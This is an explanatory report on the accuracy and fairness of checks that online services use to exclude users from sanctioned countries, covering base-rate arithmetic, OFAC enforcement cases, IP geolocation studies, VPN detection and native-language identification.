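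American sanctions do not automatically qualify as such a law, and EU law forbids European companies to comply with some of them. Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the German branch of Bank Melli Iran, which the United States had put back under sanctions in 2018. The Court of Justice held in 2021 that the prohibition applied even though no American authority had ordered the cancellation. If the evidence suggested that the company had acted to comply with US sanctions, the company had to prove another reason. But judges also had to consider whether restoring the contracts would cause disproportionate losses to Telekom, whose group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

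## How rare targets and shared signals produce false flags

Whether a check is proportionate depends partly on how many people it wrongly flags. Even a good signal can wrongly flag many people, because most services have far more eligible users than restricted ones.

### From the base rate to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the share of restricted users whom the signal flags, and *f* the false flag rate. Out of N users, bN are restricted, and the signal flags tbN of them. The remaining (1 − b)N are eligible, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

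precision = tb / [tb + f(1 − b)]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The effect of rarity is easier to see if one divides the correct flags by the false ones instead:

precision / (1 − precision) = (t / f) × b / (1 − b)

The last term is the odds, before checking the signal, that a user is restricted. When the signal fires, it multiplies those odds by t / f, which is how many times as likely it is to fire for a restricted user as for an eligible one. With a base rate of 1%, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the signal must be 99 times as likely to fire for restricted users for half of its flags to be right. With a base rate of 0.1%, it must be 999 times as likely.

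### An example with invented rates

The rates in this example are invented. A service has 100,000 accounts and excludes people in one country. It can read each device's time zone and identify the language users type in.

| | Accounts | Time zone signal fires for | Language signal fires for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted users | 1,000 | 60% | 90% |
| Diaspora users | 5,000 | 8% | 60% |
| Other eligible users | 94,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

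If the service uses only the time zone, it flags 600 restricted users, 400 diaspora users and 94 others, so its precision is 55% (600 of 1,094). It wrongly flags only 494 of the 99,000 eligible users, or one in 200, but diaspora users, who are 5% of eligible users, receive 81% of these false flags. A diaspora user is 80 times as likely to be flagged as any other eligible user.

Precision depends heavily on the number of targets. If only 100 of the accounts belonged to restricted users and the rates stayed the same, precision would be 11%. Few operators publish enough for outsiders to estimate a real base rate.

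Restricted users also have a reason to change their clocks once they learn that the service reads them. If the signal then fires for only 10% of them, the service catches 100 instead of 600, and the check's precision falls to 17%. The diaspora's false flags stay at 400, because permitted users have no reason to hide anything and probably don't know that their clocks matter. Total flags fall from 1,094 to 594, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign that the check is deterring restricted users.

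### Why a second signal helps less than it seems

To reduce false flags, the service now flags an account only if both the time zone and language signals fire. If we assume for now that the two signals are independent within each group, a diaspora user's clock setting doesn't help predict the language they type. Multiplying the rates then gives 540 flagged restricted users (60% × 90% of 1,000), 240 flagged diaspora users (8% × 60% of 5,000) and, on average, less than one other flagged user. Precision rises to 69% and the number of false flags falls by half, but almost all of the people still wrongly flagged are diaspora users.

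This happens because the same ancestry can trigger both signals. The language signal is 180 times as likely to fire for a restricted user as for an eligible user with no ties to the country, but only 1.5 times as likely as for a diaspora user. It is therefore strong evidence that someone comes from the country but very weak evidence that they are still there. It clears the 94 others, whose clocks were probably wrong by accident, but does little to clear an emigrant who keeps her clock on the time of her parents' city and writes to them in their language.

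A cruder signal could do much better in combination with the time zone if its errors were unrelated to ancestry. Suppose the service had a check of present location that flagged 90% of restricted users and 5% of eligible users, whatever their origins. On its own, this check would wrongly flag 4,950 people, more than the language signal's 3,470. Combined with the time zone, it would wrongly flag only 20 people in the diaspora and about 5 others, and precision would be 96%.

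An operator can also overestimate its accuracy. It usually has no list of diaspora users and may treat all eligible users as one pool, where 0.5% of people show the time zone signal and 3.5% show the language signal. If it multiplies these rates, it expects about 17 false flags and concludes that a user with both signals is 97% likely to be restricted. The real figures are 240 false flags and 69%. The signals may be independent among diaspora users and among other eligible users, but not across the whole pool, because the same 5,000 diaspora users account for most of the eligible users who show either signal.

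The two signals are probably not independent within the groups either. Emigrants who keep their old clock setting are probably in closer touch with home than those who don't, and more likely to write in its language. If all 400 diaspora users with the old clock setting also set off the language signal, requiring both signals still flags all of them, and precision is 57%. If the overlap is just as complete in the other two groups, the service flags the same 1,094 people as before. The rates in the first table are compatible with any precision from 50% to 100%, depending on how the signals overlap. An operator can measure that overlap only by testing both signals together on people whose status it already knows.

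| Rule | Restricted users flagged | Diaspora users flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time zone | 600 | 400 | 94 | 55% |
| Time zone, after evasion | 100 | 400 | 94 | 17% |
| Time zone and language, independent | 540 | 240 | under 1 | 69% |
| Time zone and language, complete overlap in the diaspora | 540 | 400 | under 1 | 57% |
| Time zone and crude location check | 540 | 20 | 5 | 96% |

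### Why error rates differ between groups

An operator accused of flagging eligible users of one origin more often than others may reply that the gap is mathematically unavoidable. The reply is partly right. Solving Bayes' rule for the false flag rate gives

f = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × t.

If two groups have different base rates, they must also differ in at least one of precision, the share of restricted users caught, and the false flag rate.

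Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right. In the data, which came from a Florida county, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so equal reliability made unequal error rates inevitable. Chouldechova calculated that, at the same precision, black defendants would have the same false flag rate as white defendants only if the score missed around 70% of the black defendants who reoffended.

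Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have no cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Scores mean the same thing in each group, so that among people with a score of 0.3, 30% really are restricted (to use the example of an online service).
- Restricted users have the same average score, *x*, in each group.
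- Eligible users have the same average score, *y*, in each group.

The first condition implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, so bx + (1 − b)y = b, and therefore y = (1 − x) × b / (1 − b). Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, so that the scores are never wrong. The three conditions are thus compatible only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, and that the result holds for human judges as well as for software.

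Rules about countries make base rates differ between groups by design. In the imaginary service with 10,000 users that bans people with Shanghai clocks, 50 of the 400 users of Chinese origin are in China, compared with 10 of the other 9,600. If the service caught the same share of restricted users in both groups, with the same precision, its false flag rate would be 137 times as high for users of Chinese origin. In the example, the ratio is 96. So the ratio alone doesn't prove that anyone treated the two groups differently, or that better tuning would have closed the gap.

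Forcing groups to have equal false flag rates can also make things worse. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes an experiment on defendants' risk scores that degraded the information about black defendants until their false positive rate matched that of white defendants. Their scores were then barely better than guesses, and the black defendants whom the rule detained were "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest. False flag rates also depend on who else is in the group. A service could halve its diaspora false flag rate by signing up another 5,000 diaspora users whose clocks never set off the signal, while still wrongly flagging the same people. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all.

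But the theorem constrains the ratio between the groups, not the number of people harmed. If the 10,000-user service gathered better evidence and reached 99% precision in both groups, while still catching 48 of the 50 restricted users of Chinese origin, it would wrongly flag an average of about 0.5 people of Chinese origin instead of 35. The ratio would still be large, but almost nobody would be wrongly flagged. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that the conflict disappears if there are no false positives. A service can come close to that by checking its suspicions before acting on them.

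The harm also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova showed that, when there are only two possible penalties, the average penalties for innocent people in the two groups differ by the gap between the groups' false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the penalties. If a service replaces bans with ten-minute checks, the gap in false flag rates stays the same, but the resulting harm shrinks in proportion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes tests that only trigger a second look, where equal rates of missed cases may be what matters, from decisions that take away someone's liberty, where equal false positive rates matter most. A ban without an appeal is closer to the second situation, though far less serious.

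The theorem also doesn't show that the operator's estimates of the base rates are correct. Chouldechova warned that her data recorded only the reoffending that was detected, and that her findings could mislead if the police caught one group more often than the other. A service has the same problem if its reviewers look harder at accounts with links to one country. They will find more restricted users among those accounts, and the resulting figures will seem to justify even closer scrutiny.

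### How much suspicion is enough

An operator must also decide how likely a user has to be restricted before it acts. Suppose that the probability is *q*, that a false flag costs c(false flag), and that a missed user costs c(missed user). If the operator flags the user, its expected cost is (1 − q) × c(false flag), and if it lets the user through, its expected cost is q × c(missed user). Flagging is cheaper when

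q > c(false flag) / [c(false flag) + c(missed user)].

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the operator should flag a user who is more likely than not to be restricted. If missing a restricted user is 99 times as bad as a false flag, a 1% probability is enough. In the service with 100,000 accounts, 1% of accounts belong to restricted users, so for an operator with no signals, banning everyone would be as bad as banning nobody.

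If the time zone and language signals are independent among restricted users and among permitted users, a user who sets off both is 69% likely to be restricted. The probability is 19% for a user who sets off only the time zone signal, 10% for only the language signal and 0.04% for neither. The best rule for flagging users therefore depends on how harmful it is to flag a permitted user compared with missing a restricted one.

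| Cost of a missed user, if a false flag costs 1 | Threshold | Accounts to flag | Restricted users flagged | Diaspora users flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Both signals | 540 | 240 | under 1 |
| 5 | 17% | Time zone, whatever the language | 600 | 400 | 94 |
| 99 | 1% | Either signal | 960 | 3,160 | 564 |

If missing a restricted user counts as 99 times worse than a false flag, the service's best choice is to flag 63% of its diaspora users, though only one flag in five is correct. Moving from the second rule to the third catches 360 more restricted users but adds 3,230 false flags. Giving missed users this much weight also leads operators to keep using a signal that people evade. After evasion, a flag based on time zone alone is correct only 17% of the time. An operator that weighed both mistakes equally would stop acting on it, but one with a 1% threshold would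 continue.

The threshold therefore depends on whose losses the operator counts. A false flag may lose the company one subscription, but the user may lose stored work or a tool needed for a job. If the company counted the user's loss too and gave a false flag a weight of 20 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 1% to 17%, and the service would again flag only on the time zone. Even in criminal justice, where a missed case can mean a violent crime, the estimates that Chouldechova cites put the harm of a missed reoffender at between 2.6 and somewhat over 15 times that of a false alarm. Those ratios imply thresholds of about 28% and 6%.

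### What the US Treasury charges for missed users

Companies aren't required to count their users' losses, but American companies must consider the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions. Several of its settlements concern firms that had customer location data and did not use it.

BitPay, an Atlanta company that processes digital-currency payments for shops, screened the shops but not their customers, although it received some buyers' names, addresses and phone numbers and, from November 2017, their IP addresses. OFAC (2021) found 2,102 transactions, worth about $129,000, by people who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. BitPay paid $507,375 to settle. ShapeShift, a digital-currency exchange that has since closed, did not screen IP addresses, although it conceded that they were the "only available indicator" of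 its users' location. OFAC (2025) settled that case for $750,000 in September 2025, down from a starting figure of $39.5 million, partly because the company had little money left.

Checking location only at signup also misses restricted users. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken checked IP addresses when customers opened accounts but did not block later transactions based on IP address, so people who had signed up elsewhere traded from Iran. Kraken paid $362,159 and promised to spend another $100,000 on its controls. OFAC (2022) cited the failure to check later activity as the aggravating factor.

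The broker Interactive Brokers settled with OFAC for $11.8 million in July 2025. Most of the 12,367 apparent violations involved just over 200 customers in Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea. Nearly all of them had given the company information indicating that they lived elsewhere, but IP data contradicted this. The company had also left Crimea off its list of blocked addresses until May 2019, and the Crimean city of Sevastopol until June 2021. OFAC (2025) counted it in the company's favour that the violations made up less than a millionth of its trading volume, but the company still had to pay a penalty.

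Both layers of IP address blocking failed on TradeStation's mobile app. New software made one layer read the address of the broker's own American server instead of the customer's, and an employee forgot to turn the other layer back on after an update. A subscription to daily alerts about blocked attempts then lapsed, and for more than eight months nobody acted on the missing alerts. Customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades, on which the firm earned less than $2,000. TradeStation reported itself and settled with OFAC for $1,110,661 in March 2026 (OFAC, 2026).

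That is more than 550 times what TradeStation earned from the trades. If a firm expected to pay at that rate for every missed user, and lost only the ordinary revenue from a user it blocked by mistake, its threshold would be below 0.2%. But the authorities don't discover every missed user. If they discovered one in ten, the threshold would be just under 2%. A cautious lawyer may look at the legal maximum, though, which was $620 million for BitPay and $272 million for Kraken. The base penalty also rises steeply when staff act knowingly. Exodus, which makes software for holding digital currency, helped users in Iran 254 times. OFAC (2025) set the base penalty at $1,000 for each of the 242 ordinary cases and $377,700 for each of the other 12, in which staff knew about the sanctions but still recommended VPNs to get round another company's block. Exodus settled for $3.1 million in December 2025.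 OFAC moved its penalty rules to a new part of the federal regulations in September 2026, but the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the changes as recording existing practice.

OFAC did not weigh the harm to customers blocked by mistake in any of these settlements, so a firm reading them has good reason to lower its threshold for blocking. But the settlements support checking IP addresses much more than they support acting on weak signals. BitPay and ShapeShift had ignored their address data, and TradeStation's controls had broken down. OFAC did not fault any of the firms for failing to check a customer's clock settings or language, and it asked for controls suited to the risk. Sanctions penalties also explain little about rules that a company adopts for its own reasons, such as an AI developer's decision not to serve China.

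The Interactive Brokers case also gives reviewers a reason not to clear a flag. The company's software correctly flagged a customer as a possible match for someone on the US sanctions list over Venezuela, but staff dismissed the alert as a false positive. They took more than a month to block another flagged customer, during which the company processed two transfers worth about $339,000. OFAC counted both customers' transactions as apparent violations, a risk that companies avoid if they refuse customers during a review.

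In the Exodus notice, OFAC advised companies to screen for location using IP addresses and information customers supply, such as a passport or a statement of where they come from. Neither the passport nor the statement shows where a customer is now, so a firm that followed the advice mechanically could refuse an Iranian engineer who has lived in Toronto for ten years.

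## Tests of locating users by network address

OFAC penalised companies for ignoring their customers' IP addresses, which is reasonable only if an address usually reveals the right country. It does for ordinary home connections, and the best current databases give the wrong country less than 1% of the time. But an address shows where traffic reaches the open internet, which for some people is far from where they are.

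### How the databases are built

Vendors such as MaxMind, IPinfo, IP2Location and DB-IP estimate one location for each block of addresses. They start from the registries' records of who holds a block and in which country the holder registered it, though the holder may use the block elsewhere. Many network operators also publish a *geofeed*, a file that lists their blocks and where they use them, and vendors have to decide how far to trust it.

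Vendors can check both against delay measurements. A computer in a known place sends a short message to the address and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 km and the address is within 1,000 km. Measurements from several places narrow the area. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a machine that must be roughly in Belgium because it is within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark. Indirect cable routes and busy routers also slow replies, so a long delay is weak evidence that the address is far away. Delays are therefore better at showing that a listed location is impossible than at finding the true one.

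### What the tests found

Early tests of geolocation databases found large errors. *A Study of Geolocation Databases* (2010) describes four addresses at a single site of an American carrier. Two databases placed them in Australia, two in Singapore and one in Afghanistan. In *HLOC* (2017), delay measurements ruled out 44% of the locations that MaxMind's free database gave for a set of routers, and about 12% of IP2Location's. Gharaibeh and colleagues reported in the same year that databases often agreed with one another about routers and were still wrong, so checking one database against another tells an operator less than it might expect. MaxMind has advertised country-level accuracy of 99.8%. That figure can be reconciled with the router results, because routers are part of the network itself and are harder to locate than the customers a service might ban.

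In *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, Marques and Gasser (2026) used six months of network delay data to check whether the locations estimated by geolocation databases were physically possible. The data came from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of more than 14,000 small measuring devices. On the last day, 30 June, it covered about 1.07 million addresses in the older IPv4 format and 334,000 in the newer IPv6 format. Depending on the vendor, the estimated country was possible for 93.6% to 98.7% of IPv4 addresses and 80.7% to 89.0% of IPv6 addresses.

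A possible country may still be the wrong one, so these figures could overstate the databases' accuracy. The sample tends to understate it, since RIPE Atlas often measures routers and the servers of large websites. Delays contradicted 4% to 21% of the exact locations estimated for IPv4 routers, but only 1% to 3% of those for other IPv4 addresses. Both authors work for IPinfo, which came first in most of the comparisons and builds its database largely from delay measurements. This is a reason to doubt the ranking more than the general level of accuracy.

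Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, tested the same four vendors' databases against known locations. Of their 37,302 observations from 175 countries, 16,010 came from RIPE Atlas devices whose owners had reported the devices' locations. The rest came from internet speed tests at schools in a UNICEF project that records the schools' coordinates. Each database named the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases, but distance errors were much larger on mobile networks than on fixed ones.

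| Vendor | Country possible, IPv4 | Country possible, IPv6 | Median error, fixed networks | Median error, mobile networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPinfo | 98.7% | 89.0% | 8 km | 179 km |
| DB-IP | 95.8% | 80.7% | 16 km | 207 km |
| IP2Location | 94.2% | 81.5% | 3 km | 186 km |
| MaxMind | 93.6% | 81.5% | 13 km | 204 km |

The first two columns of figures come from Marques and Gasser and the last two from Nabi and colleagues. The teams did not always test the same edition of a vendor's product, but paying for the commercial edition seems to matter little. IP2Location gave Nabi and colleagues its commercial database, which had a median error of 17 km overall, compared with 19 km for the free one. On mobile networks, the median error was the same for both.

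### What the average leaves out

The figure of under 1% excludes many of the hardest cases. Nabi and colleagues dropped every address that appeared at more than one school or device, because it probably belonged to a relay or to many customers at once and they could not tell where it really was. That was sensible for their study, but an online service also has to handle users at such addresses.

The mistakes cluster even among the remaining addresses. IP2Location and MaxMind each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. Since 1% of the sample is 373 observations, Fiji must account for more than two fifths of each vendor's country errors. In Europe, the usual mistake was to place someone across a nearby border, such as in France instead of Germany.

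Estimates were more than 100 km out for 53% to 61% of observations in Asia and 66% to 72% in Africa, against 9% to 20% in Europe. Yet Asia had the fewest observations placed in the wrong country, because most of its errors stayed within the same country. It is therefore much safer to use these estimates to enforce a rule about whole countries than a rule about regions. An operator that serves Ukraine but excludes Crimea and Donetsk needs the finer estimate, and the vendor's stated margin of error may not show how accurate that estimate is. MaxMind publishes a radius of likely error with each location, but 51% of the observations fell outside it. In the worst tenth of cases, the true error was at least ten times the radius.

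A location error wrongly flags an eligible user only if it places them in a restricted country, while the opposite error lets a restricted user in. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) reports about 1,900 addresses for which delay data contradicted the country listed in databases. Compared with the delay data, the databases placed too many of these addresses in Britain, France and Germany and too few in China. For a service that excludes China, errors in that direction lead to missed users rather than false flags. The paper started from addresses that already looked anomalous, so it does not show how common such errors are.

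### Users whose traffic surfaces elsewhere

A phone roaming abroad often connects to the internet through its home operator, so its address is in the home country. Travel eSIMs, phone plans that people download before a trip, make the route harder to trace because the seller, the operator and the exit point may be in three countries. Motallebighomi, Veara and colleagues (2025), in *eSIMplicity or eSIMplification?*, bought plans from 25 providers and used them all at one location in the United States. According to IPinfo, 15 of the addresses were American and the other ten were in Poland, China, Singapore, Denmark, Norway, Germany, England and the Isle of Man.

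One of the two Chinese addresses came with a plan from Holafly, an Irish company. A service that blocks Chinese addresses would turn away a Holafly customer in Boston, who would have no reason to suspect the phone plan. iTnews' *Travel eSIMs secretly route traffic over Chinese and undisclosed networks* quotes the researchers as writing that the address failed to match the physical location "in almost all cases". That is true of cities, but in their table three in five addresses matched the correct country. The vendors disagreed about one address, which IPinfo and DB-IP put in the United States and MaxMind put in Britain.

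A roaming user's traffic may enter the public internet outside the home operator's country. *Unraveling the Airalo Ecosystem* (2024) examined 16 eSIMs from the reseller Airalo that sent traffic through a third party's hub. For eight of them, the hub was farther from the user than the home operator's country was. Traffic on a Turkey plan from a Polish operator entered the internet in Amsterdam. Roaming can also let restricted users through. A visitor to Shanghai whose Dutch SIM sends all traffic home appears to be in the Netherlands, so a rule based on present location misses him.

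Satellite customers have a similar problem because their traffic reaches the internet through a ground station, which may be in another country. This probably explains the Fijian connections listed as American. Customers in small countries can also be misplaced if their operator runs its gateways abroad. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and Weippl (2024), in *Why E.T. Can't Phone Home*, found that operators in Latvia and the Bahamas ran their gateways for Wi-Fi calling in Sweden and Jamaica. If such an operator sent web traffic the same way, all its customers would appear to be in the gateway's country. Nabi and colleagues found 15 observations from the Turks and Caicos Islands that two databases listed in Jamaica, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

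IPv4 addresses are scarce, so companies sell and lease them, and a block can move from a Russian provider to a Kazakh one while databases still list it as Russian. Livadariu and colleagues found in 2020 that databases tended to misplace addresses that had moved between networks, as well as those of networks with a worldwide presence. The new provider's customers appear to be in the old provider's country until the database vendor notices and the service installs the correction. IPinfo releases new data daily and DB-IP monthly, but a service can leave an old copy in place for years. Reconnecting doesn't help an affected customer if the provider assigns another address from the same block.

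Many employers send their staff's traffic through a corporate VPN, which can make users appear to be in the wrong country. An engineer in Munich may appear to be at a head office in Shanghai, and a location rule would wrongly flag him. If the Shanghai company owns most of his employer, however, Anthropic's ownership rule excludes him anyway, so the decision is correct even though the inferred location is wrong. The location rule also misses staff in Shanghai whose German employer routes all traffic through Frankfurt.

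### Many customers behind one address

There are only 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and the registries had handed out nearly all of them by the early 2010s. Internet providers responded by putting many customers behind one address, a technique called *carrier-grade network address translation* (CGNAT). Customers don't choose it and seldom know about it. A shared address often still gives the right country, but if 1,000 subscribers share one and an operator blocks it because one of them resold access to a restricted user, the other 999 also lose the service.

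In *One IP address, many users*, a study that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare published in October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed examined how websites treat addresses shared by many subscribers. Websites that use Cloudflare can limit how many requests they accept from an address in a given time. They applied such limits to shared addresses three times as often as to others, although Cloudflare's software classed, on average, only 7% of the requests from a shared address as coming from bots, against 13.1% for other addresses. The likely reason is that all the subscribers' requests count towards the same limit. If a site allows 100 requests a minute from each address, 500 subscribers who share an address and each send one request a minute exceed the limit fivefold, though none of them has done anything unusual.

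Shared addresses are most common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, and African providers put more customers behind each one. North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, before most people elsewhere were online. Giotsas and Fayed did not publish throttling rates by country, so the conclusion that users in these regions are throttled more is an inference from where sharing is common and how websites treat shared addresses. The inference is still strong, unless websites are more lenient with African addresses than with other shared ones.

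### Detecting relays and locating them

Giotsas and Fayed also trained a classifier to distinguish relay addresses from CGNAT and ordinary addresses. They collected 180,000 relay addresses from public directories and by subscribing to VPN services, along with more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses and almost 900,000 ordinary ones. The classifier used the variety of devices behind an address, its traffic volume and the range of sites its users visited. It also used the same measures for the surrounding block of 256 addresses, because carriers set aside whole blocks for sharing while relays are more scattered.

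The classifier put 98% of the test addresses in the right class. Most of its errors were relays that it mistook for CGNAT addresses, usually because broadband customers used the same address block. Someone evading a check would want a relay like this, because its traffic is hard to tell from that of households. The test also covered only relays that Cloudflare could find, so it left out private relays that no directory lists, such as one in a relative's flat.

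Internet providers are better placed to detect relays because they carry the traffic between the customer and the relay. *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (2024) describes an eight-day trial of software that looked for OpenVPN, a common VPN protocol. The software flagged 3,638 connections, and the researchers found evidence that 3,245 of them (89%) used OpenVPN. The other 393 may have been false alarms or OpenVPN connections that the researchers couldn't confirm. Websites can't use this method because they receive only the traffic that leaves the relay.

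Even perfect detection of relays would wrongly flag many eligible users. Maghsoudlou, Vermeulen and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the VPN Ecosystem in the Wild*, found 9.8 million VPN servers and traced 2.6% of the traffic at a large European internet provider to them. The share of traffic is not the share of users, but if the two were equal, about 2,570 of the 99,000 eligible users in the imaginary service would be on relays. If all 1,000 restricted users were also on relays, and the service flagged every account using one, only 28% of the flags would be correct.

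Recognising a relay also does not reveal where its user is. This became a legal issue in Utah, where large adult sites had blocked local addresses rather than check visitors' ages, and people turned to VPNs. Lawmakers then made the sites responsible for anyone physically in Utah, whatever their apparent location. Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, sued, arguing that no current technology can reliably locate someone who is deliberately hiding. *Age Verification Meets the Limits of Technology* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that a federal judge suspended that clause on 24 September 2026 while the case continues.

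A VPN server may also be outside the country its provider advertises. Zachary Weinberg, then a doctoral student, used a VPN server advertised as Saudi to see which websites Saudi Arabia censored. A gambling site that should have been blocked opened normally, and the server turned out to be in a German data centre, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Weinberg and colleagues then tested 2,269 servers from seven VPN services, which together advertised locations in 222 countries and territories. Most of the servers did not respond to direct timing messages, so the team timed connections through them to computers in known places, allowing for the time the messages took to reach the server.

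A third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. Many were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as the Czech Republic, Germany and the Netherlands. One service claimed to have servers in North Korea, Vatican City and all but seven of the world's other sovereign states. In *ICLab* (2019), researchers seeking relays for measuring censorship could confirm locations in only 55 of 216 advertised countries. They had deliberately chosen a strict test, which rejected some relays whose locations were correctly advertised.

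The geolocation databases tended to agree with the VPN companies about where servers were, which matters to a service that relies on those databases. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that companies still use database entries to make a server elsewhere appear to be in the advertised country, and that a standard delay check detects this. A seller of access therefore needs only an address that the databases list in a permitted country, not a machine there. Some phone plans now also let customers choose their apparent location. Saily, one of the eSIM providers that Motallebighomi and colleagues tested, offers 82 options.

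### Bluesky's block of Mississippi

On 22 August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked people whose IP addresses placed them in Mississippi, after the US Supreme Court allowed the state to enforce a law requiring social networks to check users' ages. The company said in *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law* (2025) that it lacked the resources to comply, and penalties could reach $10,000 per user.

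Bluesky's block on Mississippi soon locked out some users outside the state too. TechCrunch, as summarised in Slashdot's *Bluesky Blocks Mississippi Over Age Verification Law*, attributed this to mobile companies that routed their customers' traffic through servers in Mississippi. Paul Frazee, Bluesky's chief technology officer, acknowledged "some inaccuracies" the next day and said the company was preparing an update to its location detection. The Nexus of Privacy's *Mississippi, Bluesky, Blacksky, the ATmosphere, Mastodon, and the Fediverse* notes that people in Mississippi could still reach the network through other companies' apps. The block lasted until 8 December, when Bluesky readmitted adults, according to the Mississippi Free Press.

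These errors were predictable. Mississippi is about 275 km wide, not much more than the median error of 179 to 207 km that Nabi and colleagues measured on mobile networks. Most of their mobile data came from schools in poorer countries, so American carriers may do better, but placing a user in the right state is still much harder than placing them in the right country. Bluesky did not say how many people it had wrongly blocked.

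### X's country labels

In November 2025 the social network X began showing on each profile the country where the account was based and the country where it was created. X inferred where an account was based from its "aggregated IP addresses", according to the help page that Social Media Today quotes. Fortune (2025) reported that several accounts supporting Donald Trump's political movement, some with thousands of followers, had labels naming foreign countries. Other users treated the labels as proof of foreign interference.

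Within hours, X stopped showing the country where each account was created. Nikita Bier, its head of product, said this information was "not 100%" reliable for old accounts (Axios, 2025). The errors affected people who had signed up through a VPN or on devices whose traffic passed through another region's servers. Bier also admitted that some current locations were wrong because X had estimated them with an older database. X's notice warned that recent travel could change the label, so a label might show where someone lived or where they had been on holiday. Bier also denied a rumour that X had shown the US Department of Homeland Security's account as based in Israel, since X had never displayed a location for that account.

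None of these people lost access, but they could not easily rebut the label, and readers could not tell them from impostors whom the label had correctly exposed. Accurate labels also carried a risk. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warned that revealing users' countries could expose them to repression from abroad. X let users show a broad region instead of a country but did not let them turn the label off.

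Bier promised an upgrade that would make the labels "nearly 99.99%" accurate, according to a news report on LexisNexis. That forecast is far higher than the accuracy either of the 2026 studies found for country estimates from single addresses. X can combine many addresses per account over months, which gives it an advantage over a database lookup. Even at 99.99% accuracy, a network with 500 million accounts would mislabel 50,000 of them.

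## Tests of language and time zone as signs of origin

A relay doesn't change a user's language or clock setting, so an operator that suspects a relay may check both. Inferring a writer's nationality from a message takes three steps, which people often treat as one: identifying the language of the text, the writer's native language, and the writer's country. A program can identify languages nearly perfectly and still be little help in determining nationality.

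Identifying the language of a text is the easiest part, though short messages can be difficult. *Where in the World are You?* (2013) compared three programs with human classification of 4,000 tweets from Cairo, Montreal, San Diego and Tokyo, and the best program matched the human classification on 76% of them. It nearly always recognised Arabic in Arabic script but failed on all 89 Arabic tweets written in Latin letters. Current software is much better and can identify a paragraph of Chinese or Russian with little doubt. The interface language is a less reliable guide to the language a person writes in. It matched the language of the tweet 91% of the time in San Diego but only 76% in bilingual Montreal.

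A restricted user can evade a language check by writing in English, as many programmers do anyway. The operator would then have to recognise a Chinese or Russian speaker from their English.

### Guessing a native language from English

*Native-language identification* means guessing a writer's first language from something they wrote in another language. It works because people carry habits from their first language into others. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, found that Chinese, Japanese and Korean researchers used fewer articles such as "the" than Europeans did, which fits the lack of articles in their own languages.

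The standard test for identifying a writer's native language has long been TOEFL11, a collection of 12,100 essays by learners of English. According to *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (2024), it contains 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages, with an average length of 348 words. Random guessing would be right 9% of the time. The languages include Chinese but not Russian. *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, without special training, identified the writer's native language correctly for 91.7% of the test essays, 2.7 percentage points above the previous record. The older GPT-3.5 scored 74%.

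Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, got better results by not asking the model for an answer at all. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 a sentence saying that an English learner with a certain first language had written the following text, and then the text itself. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, so the researchers could calculate how well the essay fitted each candidate language ℓ:

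S(ℓ) = Σ log p(x<sub>t</sub> | sentence naming ℓ, x<sub>1</sub> … x<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the t-th piece of the essay, and the program picks the language with the highest total. The researchers first masked names, nationalities, places and non-English words, so that the model could not rely on clues such as a mention of Istanbul.

| Text | Candidate languages | Average length | Accuracy |
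|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL essays, GPT-4 (2023) | 11 | 348 words | 91.7% |
| TOEFL essays, Llama 3.1 (2026) | 9 | 348 words | 96.0% |
| Other learners' essays, Llama 3.1 (2026) | 9 | 193 words | 92.0% |
| Transcripts of learners' speech, Llama 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 472 words | 84.1% |
| Researchers' abstracts up to 2015 (Utami and Sasano) | 8 | One abstract | 72.8% |
| Researchers' abstracts, 2023–2025 (Utami and Sasano) | 8 | One abstract | 63.3% |

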